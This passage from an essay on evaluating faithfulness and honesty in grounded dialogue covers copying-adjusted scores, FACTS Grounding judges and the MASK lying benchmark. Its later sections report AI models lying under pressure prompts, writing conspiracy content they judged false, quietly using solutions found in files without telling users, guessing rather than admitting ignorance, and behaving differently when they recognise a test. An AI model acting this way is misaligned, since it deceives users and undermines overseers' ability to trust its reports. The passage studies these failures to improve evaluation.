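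Those four points form a curve. A system deserves credit only for how far it lies above the curve at its own level of coverage. Ladhak and colleagues call this distance effective faithfulness. They plotted an ordinary BART model on this chart, along with two methods meant to make models more faithful. These were loss truncation, mentioned earlier, and DAE, which trains only on the words that an automatic checker accepts.

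They also tested whether rewording has to reduce faithfulness by building "oracles" that use the human verdicts to choose between finished headlines. The cautious oracle keeps BART's ordinary headline if it is faithful and otherwise takes one from a model that copies more. The ambitious oracle takes the most faithful headline from the four curve models, preferring the one with the least copying. They then trained a classifier to make a similar choice without human help. The last two columns below come from drawing straight lines between the points of the curve.

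| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Curve at that coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Cautious oracle | 77.7% | 89.6% | 87.4% | +2.1 |
| Ambitious oracle | 63.6% | 98.0% | 81.1% | +16.9 |
| Trained classifier | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss truncation and DAE are both more faithful than ordinary BART, and both copy more. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from copying. Their results support a narrower claim, that neither method does better than plain BART trained on examples with more copying. Along the curve, loss truncation's extra coverage would raise faithfulness by only about 0.6 points, but its faithfulness is 3.8 points above ordinary BART's, because ordinary BART is less faithful than the curve implies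 for the amount it copies. With 200 headlines per system, gaps of a point or two could be chance, and on the study's other dataset DAE scored above the curve.

The oracle result is more encouraging because it suggests that the models could already write faithful paraphrases. For almost every article, at least one of the four models had written a faithful headline, and it was often not the one that copied most. The 98% is somewhat inflated because the same verdicts were used to choose and score the headlines, so any mistaken "faithful" verdict raised the oracle's score. Still, the trained classifier reached only 84.2% at nearly the same coverage because it could not reliably identify the faithful paraphrases.

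### Adding credit for rewording

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, put rewording into the score itself. Let $p_n$ be the share of a summary's runs of $n$ words that also occur in the source. Let $\ell$ be the length of the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the summary's length. Abstractiveness $A$ is one minus the harmonic mean of five such overlaps, and the adjusted score $\mu$ combines it with factuality $F$, the share of summary sentences that the source supports:

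$$A = 1 - \frac{5}{\frac{1}{p_1}+\frac{1}{p_2}+\frac{1}{p_3}+\frac{1}{p_4}+\frac{1}{\ell}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{\phi F + A}{\phi + 1}.$$

They set $\phi = 2$, so factuality counts twice as much as rewording. The reply "He first appeared in Showcase #4 October 1956", from the earlier example about the Flash, has $A = 0.15$ (leaving out a smoothing step) and $F = 1$, so $\mu = 0.72$. With the false month, November, $A$ rises to 0.44 because the wrong word breaks up a copied run. If $F$ correctly falls to 0, $\mu$ is 0.15. But if an automatic checker misses the error, $\mu$ is 0.81 and the false reply scores higher than the true one. The formula therefore makes missed errors in near-copies more damaging.

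To find out how quickly factuality falls as copying decreases, Dreyer and colleagues changed the decoding step. For every copied fragment $f$, they multiplied the summary's probability by

$$\lambda_h(|f|) = 2^{-|f|^2/h^2}.$$

With $h = 4$, copying four words in a row halves the probability and copying eight in a row divides it by 16. Inverting this penalty rewards copying instead. People judged 600 summaries from BART models in each of 17 such settings, 10,200 in all.

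For a model trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, the strongest penalty raised abstractiveness from 17.6% to 70.8% and lowered factuality from 91.2% to 76.7%. A model trained on XSum, a collection of BBC articles, rewords far more by default and had a factuality of 45.3%. The extra rewording explains only part of that gap, because on trend lines fitted to each model's results, factuality at 50% abstractiveness was 84.4% for the CNN and Daily Mail model and 56.7% for the XSum model. XSum's human-written summaries are a likely cause, since almost 77% of them contain hallucinations, according to earlier work that Ladhak and colleagues cite.

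The adjusted score changes the ranking of systems. Dreyer and colleagues showed this on a separate set of 4,200 summaries, which included five systems' summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles.

| System | Factuality | Abstractiveness | Adjusted score | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGConv | 92.5% | 5.5% | 63.5 | 1 | 3 |
| BART | 91.2% | 16.8% | 66.4 | 2 | 1 |
| BertSum | 90.0% | 14.1% | 64.7 | 3 | 2 |
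| AbsRL | 81.5% | 18.9% | 60.6 | 4 | 4 |
| BottomUp | 67.3% | 17.2% | 50.6 | 5 | 5 |

PGConv, which copies nearly everything, drops from first to third. Its 1.3-point lead over BART in factuality could have been chance, but BART's advantage in rewording is large. PGConv would stay first only if factuality counted almost nine times as much as rewording.

The weight of 2 reflects a judgment about what matters, and Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that no weight is correct in advance. With this weight, the CNN and Daily Mail model's adjusted score rose from 66.7 to 74.7 under the strongest penalty, even though the share of its sentences that were faulty rose from 9% to 23%. Anyone using the score should report $F$ and $A$ next to it.

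### What carries over to dialogue

Both studies concern summarization, but their main warning also applies to dialogue, where control tokens raised faithfulness and copying together. A developer could draw a faithfulness curve for dialogue by training models on replies with different levels of coverage. The original Wizard of Wikipedia replies suit this better than FaithDial's edited replies, which vary less in how much they copy.

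But while a summary that copies little is usually an attempt at paraphrase, a dialogue reply that copies little may be small talk or convey nothing. Suppose a system answers every message with "Good question, I'm not sure about that." It copies nothing, so $A$ is about 1, and it makes no unsupported claims, so many evaluators would also set $F$ to 1. Its adjusted score would be perfect, and it would be far above any faithfulness curve. An accurate paraphrase of an irrelevant fact would do nearly as well, because neither correction takes into account what the other speaker asked.

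### Checking whether the reply answers the request

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark does take the request into account. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 tasks, each with a document, a request written by a person and an instruction to use only the document. The documents average 2,500 tokens and run up to 32,000, and they cover fields such as finance, medicine and law.

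In one of their examples of evasion, a user asks about a company's financial report and wants the main reasons why revenue fell in the third quarter. The reply is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." This reply is fully supported by the report but tells the user nothing new.

Language models judge each reply in two stages. In the flowchart that Google DeepMind (2024) published with the benchmark, a quality judge first decides whether the reply sufficiently addresses the request, and a reply that doesn't is ineligible. A grounding judge then decides whether the document supports every claim that needs support. One unsupported claim fails the whole reply. With $N$ replies and $J$ judges, the final score is

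$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\, g_{ij},$$

where $e_i$ is 1 if reply $i$ is eligible and 0 if not, and $g_{ij}$ is 1 if judge $j$ finds it fully supported. Because the two results are multiplied, the order of the stages makes no difference to the score.

In the first version, disqualification lowered the models' average scores by only 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost the most, dropping from 85.8% to 82.9% and from first place to second. These small changes may reflect a lenient filter more than a lack of evasion. A reply was ineligible only if all three judges agreed, a rule Jacovi and colleagues chose to remove only the worst replies. They tested the judges on 450 labelled replies. The paper doesn't specify which label its error rates treat as positive, but the low disqualification rates suggest it is "ineligible". If so, the individual judges missed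 63%, 74% and 81% of the ineligible replies, and requiring all three to agree would miss at least 81%.

These judges also received only the request and the reply, because adding the document made their overall results worse. This can work when every document contains an answer, as in FACTS. It would cause problems in conversation, where determining whether an admission of ignorance is evasive requires checking the source.

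*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the tasks and replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The table shows some of its 15 results.

| Model | FACTS Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

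These models are newer than those in the first version and mostly score lower, but the judges changed, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. The combined scores also do not show whether a model such as o3 lost points for unsupported claims or for evasion. Two of the models in the table were also judges, and in the first version judges rated their own output about 3% higher on average.

Few results are available for models released in 2026. According to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest, GPT-5.2 led the grounding leaderboard in March 2026 with 76.17%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro led two of the other FACTS tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) reports 40.6% for that model, but this is an average over four tests, including questions answered from memory and questions about images. Such an average is a poor guide to grounding, because Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average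 in the December 2025 results even though three other models beat it on grounding.

A score of 76% may already be close to the highest these judges would give any model. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on 320 replies. By the reported rates, GPT-5 caught about two thirds of the unsupported replies and wrongly rejected 27% of the supported ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught about half and wrongly rejected 17%. If each judge erred at these rates on the benchmark, a model whose every reply was supported and responsive would score about 78%.

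### Counting the replies that pass both tests

A second test can have a much larger effect than it did in FACTS. In an invented example, system A mostly recites its source, so 95% of its replies are faithful but only 50% respond to the user. System B rewords its source, and 88% of its replies are faithful and 92% are responsive. On faithfulness alone, A scores seven points higher.

If the two properties are independent, the share of replies with both is $0.95 \times 0.50 = 47.5\%$ for A and $0.88 \times 0.92 \approx 81\%$ for B. They probably aren't independent, since a reply that recites the source tends to be faithful but unresponsive. B scores higher even without this assumption, because at most 50% of A's replies can have both properties and at least 80% of B's must. When two systems are closer, an evaluator has to count the replies that have both properties instead of multiplying the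 averages.

GPT-2 with control tokens is a real example of a system like A. In the 2022 audit, most of its supported replies on Wizard of Wikipedia were uncooperative.

### When quotation is the right reply

A penalty for copying assumes users are better off with new wording, which is often false in medicine and law. Suppose a leaflet says "no more than four doses in any 24 hours" and an assistant rewords this as "up to four doses a day". A patient could take four doses late in the evening and four more after midnight without breaking the reworded rule. A tenant who asks what notice a lease requires needs the exact clause, because a court will read the clause, not a paraphrase. Quotations are also easy to check, as Long and colleagues argued in defence of copying.

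The adjusted score handles such cases badly. It gives 66.7 both to a system that only quotes and never errs ($F = 100$, $A = 0$) and to one that rewords everything and gets half its sentences wrong. Dreyer and colleagues describe abstractiveness as a desirable feature of style, but grant that a system that copies heavily may still write high-quality summaries. When they asked people about informativeness and coherence, people preferred the version with less copying for CNN and Daily Mail articles, where the ordinary model copied heavily. For XSum, where the ordinary model already reworded most of its source, people preferred the ordinary version.

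It makes sense to measure copying in every evaluation but penalize it only where a paraphrase would serve users better. The responsiveness test is mostly enough to identify those cases, since it can judge a quotation by whether it answers the question. It also needs strict criteria for which parts of the source a reply quotes, because even an exact quotation can mislead, as the uncooperative surfing reply did.

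Many good answers in these fields will combine a quotation with an explanation in plain words. An evaluator can check the quotation by searching for it in the source, which requires no language model and is almost never wrong. The explanation needs a separate faithfulness score, because averaging the two scores would let an accurate quotation hide a faulty explanation.

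## What a consistency score says about honesty

A consistency score measures only whether the source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true or whether the speaker takes it to be true. For example, two-stage judging would pass a reply in which a bank's assistant quotes the bank's website accurately and answers exactly what the customer asked, even if the underlying model would reject the same statement when asked about it neutrally.

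### Faithful, true and honest

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, call an AI system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it believes what it states. They call it undeluded if what it believes is true. FaithDial's definition of a faithful reply has the same form, so all four properties fit side by side. For every statement $S$, with $K$ the source,

$$\begin{aligned}
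\text{truthful:}\quad & \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)\\
\text{honest:}\quad & \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)\\
\text{undeluded:}\quad & \text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)\\
\text{faithful:}\quad & \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow K \models S
\end{aligned}$$

Whatever a true source entails is also true, so a faithful system with a true source is truthful. Calling a faithful system honest requires another assumption, that the system believes whatever its source entails. A consistency score doesn't test whether the source is true or whether the system believes what it entails.

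Honesty in the ordinary sense also rules out misleading people with true statements. Evans and colleagues include this requirement in "broad truthfulness", along with being clear, cooperative and open about the limits of one's knowledge. They leave it out of their main standard because it is too vague to enforce.

Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether language models believe anything. The working definition of a model's "belief" below is the answer it gives consistently when asked a neutral question.

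### Five replies

The table shows the answers to the three questions for five replies. The surfing examples use the same invented source as before, and the user in the Olympics example asks only where the Games took place.

| Reply | Supported by the source? | True? | Believed by the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They took place on Mars," from a document that puts them there | Yes | No | Probably not |
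| "Surfers in Munich have ridden one for decades," from memory | No | Yes | Probably |
| "I love to surf," from a chatbot | No | No | Probably not |
| "The text doesn't cover that," when it doesn't | Not strictly | Yes | Probably |
| "Most waves fit for surfing break in the ocean," to someone who asked about other places | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The reply about Mars gets a perfect consistency score because it repeats its source, even though the source is false. An honesty measure should count the reply as a false assertion if the model consistently answers "Paris" without the document. It should not do so if the reply begins "According to the document", because the reply is then a correct claim about the document. The AIS test can't distinguish these two cases, because it puts "According to the source" in front of every reply.

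Often a model has learned nothing that contradicts the source, for instance when the source contains last year's prices. Repeating an old price is then an honest mistake. Evans and colleagues would hold a system responsible only for "negligent" falsehoods, those it could feasibly have recognized as too likely to be false. By that standard, repeating an outdated price might be excusable, but repeating a claim about the Olympics on Mars would not be.

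The sentence about Munich states a true fact that the model added from memory, and a consistency score counts it against the reply. If the model gives the same answer when asked neutrally, an honesty measure should penalize the sentence only if the reply presents the fact as coming from the source, for example by attaching a citation to it.

**"I love to surf."** In one Wizard of Wikipedia conversation, a user who is afraid of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs, and the human wizard claims to "absolutely love" it. Such remarks were common in all three datasets. The person who typed that one may have been perfectly honest. From a chatbot the same words are false, and they are dishonest if the model otherwise consistently describes itself as a program. (The small models of 2022 may have had no consistent answer, in which case the claim was imitation and not a lie.)

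FaithDial's editors replaced the invented claim with a statement that a bot can't surf. As with the paramedic reply mentioned earlier, the source doesn't support that statement either, so the invented claim and the honest correction both fail under a strict consistency score, though an honesty measure should distinguish between them.

Overlap scores rate admissions of ignorance very low, as the BEGIN results showed. An honesty measure should give credit for "The text doesn't cover that" whenever it is accurate. "I don't know" is a claim about the model's own knowledge, so it is false if the model could name the wave in Munich but gives that reply because its instructions confine it to the source.

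The misleading reply in the last row recites an irrelevant passage, yet it has the most favourable answers in the table and gets a perfect consistency score. Measuring honesty requires considering why the system chose that sentence. If training made the model prone to copying, the reply is unhelpful but not deceitful. If the operator runs a seaside resort and has instructed the assistant to steer customers away from lakes, the same reply is deceptive.

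Evans and colleagues suggest asking the system a follow-up question, such as whether a trusted third party would judge its earlier statement misleading. They call this truthfulness amplification. It works only if the system answers the follow-up truthfully, so it can extend existing trust in a system but can't establish it.

### Ignorance of the source and ignorance of the answer

Users often ask about things that the source doesn't cover. Dziri and colleagues had a linguist read 45 FaithDial conversations, and in 48% of them the user asked something that the source didn't cover. Half of the resulting admissions of ignorance followed factual questions about the topic, 30% followed personal questions and 20% followed requests for an opinion.

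They then gave two T5 models 200 unanswerable questions and had three people judge each reply. The model trained on FaithDial with the contrastive method handled 83.2% of the questions properly, compared with 33.3% for the model trained on the original Wizard of Wikipedia replies with loss truncation. The models differ in training method as well as data, so the data alone did not produce the whole 50-point gap. They probably account for most of it, though, because contrastive training made little difference to unsupported content in the comparison described earlier.

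This result is good for faithfulness but is weak evidence about honesty. FaithDial's rule for admitting ignorance depended on what was in the source, not on what a model had stored in its weights. A model that learned the rule would apologize for not knowing a fact it could easily recall if the source left that fact out. Such admissions would be evidence of honesty only if they varied with what the model can answer from memory, which this test did not examine.

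In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess when they are uncertain because training and evaluation reward guessing, much as exams reward students for it. Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Of two models with equal knowledge, the one that always guesses will rank higher.

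*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA and SWE-bench. It adds that human raters often prefer confident answers, so models trained on their preferences learn to sound confident. Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing benchmarks score answers, because those benchmarks dominate the leaderboards and adding a few hallucination tests would not offset their influence.

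One possible change is to subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points and the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - c\,(1-p),$$

which is more than the zero for abstaining only when $p > c/(1+c)$. With $c = 1$, guessing pays only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. With $c = 3$, it pays only above 75%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses $c = 1$ on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that models answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was lower by less than the margin of error. The net score therefore hides a change in how often the model abstains rather than risk a wrong answer, which shows only in the separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

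Consistency scores can reward guessing too. Suppose the source lacks the answer and a reply gets credit only if a checker finds it supported. A reply that admits the answer is missing gives the checker nothing to match, so it scores close to zero. If the checker misses 30% of invented answers that use the source's vocabulary, such an answer scores 0.3 on average. If an evaluator instead counts every admission as faithful, a system does best by never answering. To avoid both problems, the evaluator needs to record whether the source contains the answer to each question.

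A reader can't rely on a model's tone to tell which answers are guesses. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models expressed doubt in only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Of the answers without any expressed doubt, 40.2% were wrong, compared with 64.0% of the hedged ones. Models also attempted 471 answers to questions that lacked the context needed to tell what they referred to, and only 27 of those answers first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

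### Why check the source and not the belief

These figures support the main argument for scoring replies against a source, even for someone who cares most about honesty. A reader can open a cited source and compare it with the reply, but nobody can look up a model's beliefs that way. Evans and colleagues similarly argue for judging AI systems by truthfulness instead of honesty, since truthfulness can be checked without deciding what it means for a system to believe something. Checking a reply against a source is easier still because the evaluator doesn't need to know what is true. The evaluator can also use records of real conversations, without questioning the model again.

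Evans and colleagues also worry that an honesty requirement would be easy to evade. A developer could build a system so opaque that nobody could identify its beliefs. If training rewarded a system both for being honest and for asserting a particular falsehood, the system could also come to believe the falsehood and so assert it honestly. They call this second case strategic delusion.

Faithfulness has a similar loophole, because whoever controls the source decides what counts as faithful. If a company's documents contain a false claim about its product, an assistant that repeats the claim gets a perfect consistency score, so a high score is reassuring only to the extent that the source can be trusted. If nothing in the model's memory contradicts the claim, the assistant is also being honest. Evans and colleagues compare such cases to a spokesperson who believes a statement that others at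 the company know to be false. The company has lied, although the spokesperson hasn't. The same can happen when one team maintains the documents and another runs the language model.

The score also penalizes true additions. If a product was recalled after its leaflet was written, the reply with the best score will leave out the recall, even if it appears in the model's training data. This is a drawback, but unsourced additions can also be false, and a reader can't tell which are true. A system can keep the warning by retrieving a second source for it, or by labelling it as unsourced so that the reader knows to check.

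Misleading selection is a more serious problem because it leaves no sign in the score. Judging responsiveness separately catches a reply that recites a passage to avoid a question, but it may miss one that answers the question and omits the one sentence that would have changed the user's mind. Finding that omission requires checking the source for material missing from the reply, and most consistency scores examine only what the reply contains.

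The score also treats harmless small talk as error. Kamei, Shiono and colleagues criticize FaithDial's labels for this reason in *Detecting Response Generation Not Requiring Factual Judgment* (2024). They point out that opinions and feelings make a conversation engaging, and propose identifying and removing sentences that need no factual judgement before checking the rest for hallucination.

To collect examples, they split the replies into sentences and asked crowdworkers up to three questions about each one:

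1. Does the sentence only express agreement, disagreement or feedback? If so, it needs no check.
2. If not, does it provide new information? If it doesn't, it counts as a suggestion or advice and needs no check.
3. If it does, does everything in it come from the speaker's own opinions, experiences or feelings? If so, it needs no check. Otherwise it counts as objective information and does.

Three workers labelled each sentence, and the dataset contains the 1,317 sentences on which at least two agreed. Without training on these labels, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 exempted many sentences that needed checking. A fine-tuned model did better, but it exempted a sentence that opened with "I don't know" and followed this with the claim that bamboo is the fastest growing plant in the world.

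The rule also suits people better than chatbots. One exempt sentence says that the speaker's low back pain usually improves within a few weeks with rest. From a person, this is an ordinary remark that nobody needs to verify. A chatbot can't have had this experience, and a user with back pain might act on the claim. "I love to surf" would be exempt for the same reason, and Q² similarly discards questions about "I" and "my". The rule also exempts advice, although advice about medicines needs support as much as any fact does.

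A filter for chatbots could exempt agreement, sympathy and questions, and check the chatbot's claims about itself against a short description of the system. It would then reject "I love to surf" and accept "I can't surf because I'm a bot", even though the source supports neither.

### Comparing what a model states with what it believes

To test honesty directly, researchers find out what a model believes, give it a reason to say something else, and compare what it says with what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) does this with 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each example centres on a question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

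1. A prompt written by a person puts the model in a situation where the truth is inconvenient. It might ask for a press statement on behalf of someone who would benefit from the falsehood.
2. In separate conversations without that pressure, the model gets the same factual question three times. For yes-or-no questions, it also gets two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as its belief.
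3. A language model reads all the replies and extracts the answer that each one commits to, if any.
4. A program compares the answer under pressure with the belief. A mismatch is a lie. If the model evaded the question or had no consistent belief, the example goes into a separate category.

Comparing the belief with the known answer gives the model's accuracy. A model can therefore be wrong and honest, or knowledgeable and dishonest.

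| Model | Lied | Honest | Evasive or no belief | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 21.6% | 50.4% | 72.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

These are single attempts. Over ten attempts at each example, GPT-4o lied at least once on 63.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 42.1%.

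The benchmark's main score is the share of examples without a lie, so evasion and ignorance count as much as honest answers. A model that knows little can score well because it has few beliefs to contradict. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scores higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (86.9% to 73.4%), although it gave a plainly honest answer to only one example in seven.

This weakness affects the paper's best-known result. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60). When Ren and colleagues left out the examples on which a model had no consistent belief, the correlation with honesty was still negative but weaker. With ten attempts per example, the correlation disappeared. The results therefore show that knowing more doesn't make a model more honest, but it is less clear whether larger models are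 less honest.

Ren and colleagues also checked the automatic labels against 150 examples that they labelled by hand, and the two matched 86.4% of the time. They then asked GPT-4o about its earlier statements in a way meant to take it out of its role. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases that the benchmark had recorded as clearly a lie or clearly honest.

### Newer models

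Scores have risen a lot for some developers' models. The leaderboard in Scale AI's *MASK* (2025) uses the 500 private examples. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scored 95.3% in September 2025. GPT-4.5 Preview scored 56.9% and an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.9%. Evasive answers and missing beliefs make up 25% to 35% of results across models, so even Claude Sonnet 4 was plainly honest on perhaps 60% to 70% of the examples.

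According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.3%. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* covers seven newer models. Most were as honest as the old pattern would predict from the computing power behind them, or less honest, but two were highly accurate and much more honest than predicted.

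Scores can also fall. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest on MASK than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When a system prompt pushed it to, the model more often wrote in support of conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, it identified the claims as false but rated the request as low in harm.

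In a separate audit of about 4,100 simulated investigations, the same model misrepresented files, tool results and earlier messages significantly less than its predecessors. This is close to a measure of faithfulness, because it measures how accurately a model reports the material it was given. A new model can evidently be less honest under pressure than its predecessors even while it is more faithful to its input.

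Anthropic also tested copying by giving models coding tasks whose solution was already in the files, such as in a later release of the same software. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used the solution without telling the user. A checker would find such an answer fully supported by the files, and MASK would not record a lie, because it counts false statements but not omissions.

A MASK result may also have an innocent explanation. A model that writes a false press statement on request may be playing a part, and the benchmark can't fully distinguish that from an intention to deceive. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice, compared with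 35% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. A consistency score computed on ordinary conversations is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't require a staged scenario.

### What a belief test for grounded dialogue would need

About a quarter of MASK is close to grounded dialogue. In 274 of the public examples, the system prompt privately gives the model the relevant facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. Ren and colleagues assume that the model accepts these facts instead of asking what it believes, so they test for a lie by comparing the reply with the source. Contradicting the source counts as dishonesty here because the model has the facts and a motive to misstate them. Adding something that the source doesn't mention would not count.

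The assumption fails when the model has reason to doubt its source, as with the Olympics on Mars. Ren and colleagues avoided pressure prompts that offered new evidence, since these might change what a model believes partway through the test. In grounded dialogue the source is new evidence, and a model should often change its answer after reading it. A fuller test would therefore have to include the same source in the neutral conversation and ask separately what the text claims and whether the claim is true.

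The test also needs a version of each conversation without pressure. Suppose a hotel's documents mention building work next door, and a guest asks whether the rooms are quiet. If the assistant promises quiet rooms only when its instructions reward bookings, it is more likely to be lying. If it makes the same promise without that instruction, it may have overlooked the passage.

The number of model calls is a further obstacle. A MASK example concerns one statement, but a reply in conversation may contain several. If 200 replies each contain three claims, asking five neutral questions about each claim takes 3,000 additional calls, and asking separately about the text and the world doubles that to 6,000. An evaluator could avoid most of these calls by questioning the model only about the claims that matter to the user.

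With both kinds of result, an evaluator could sort each claim into one of six groups.

| | Model accepts the claim when asked | Model rejects it when asked | No consistent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the source** | Reports a source it accepts | Repeats a source it rejects | Relies on the source alone |
| **Not supported** | Adds something from memory | Asserts what it otherwise denies | Guesses |

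A consistency score measures only whether the source supports a response. An honest addition, a lie and a guess all get the same score if the source doesn't support them, although each calls for a different remedy. A developer can find a source for the honest addition and train the model to admit ignorance instead of guessing, but neither step would stop a model from lying by asserting something it otherwise denies.
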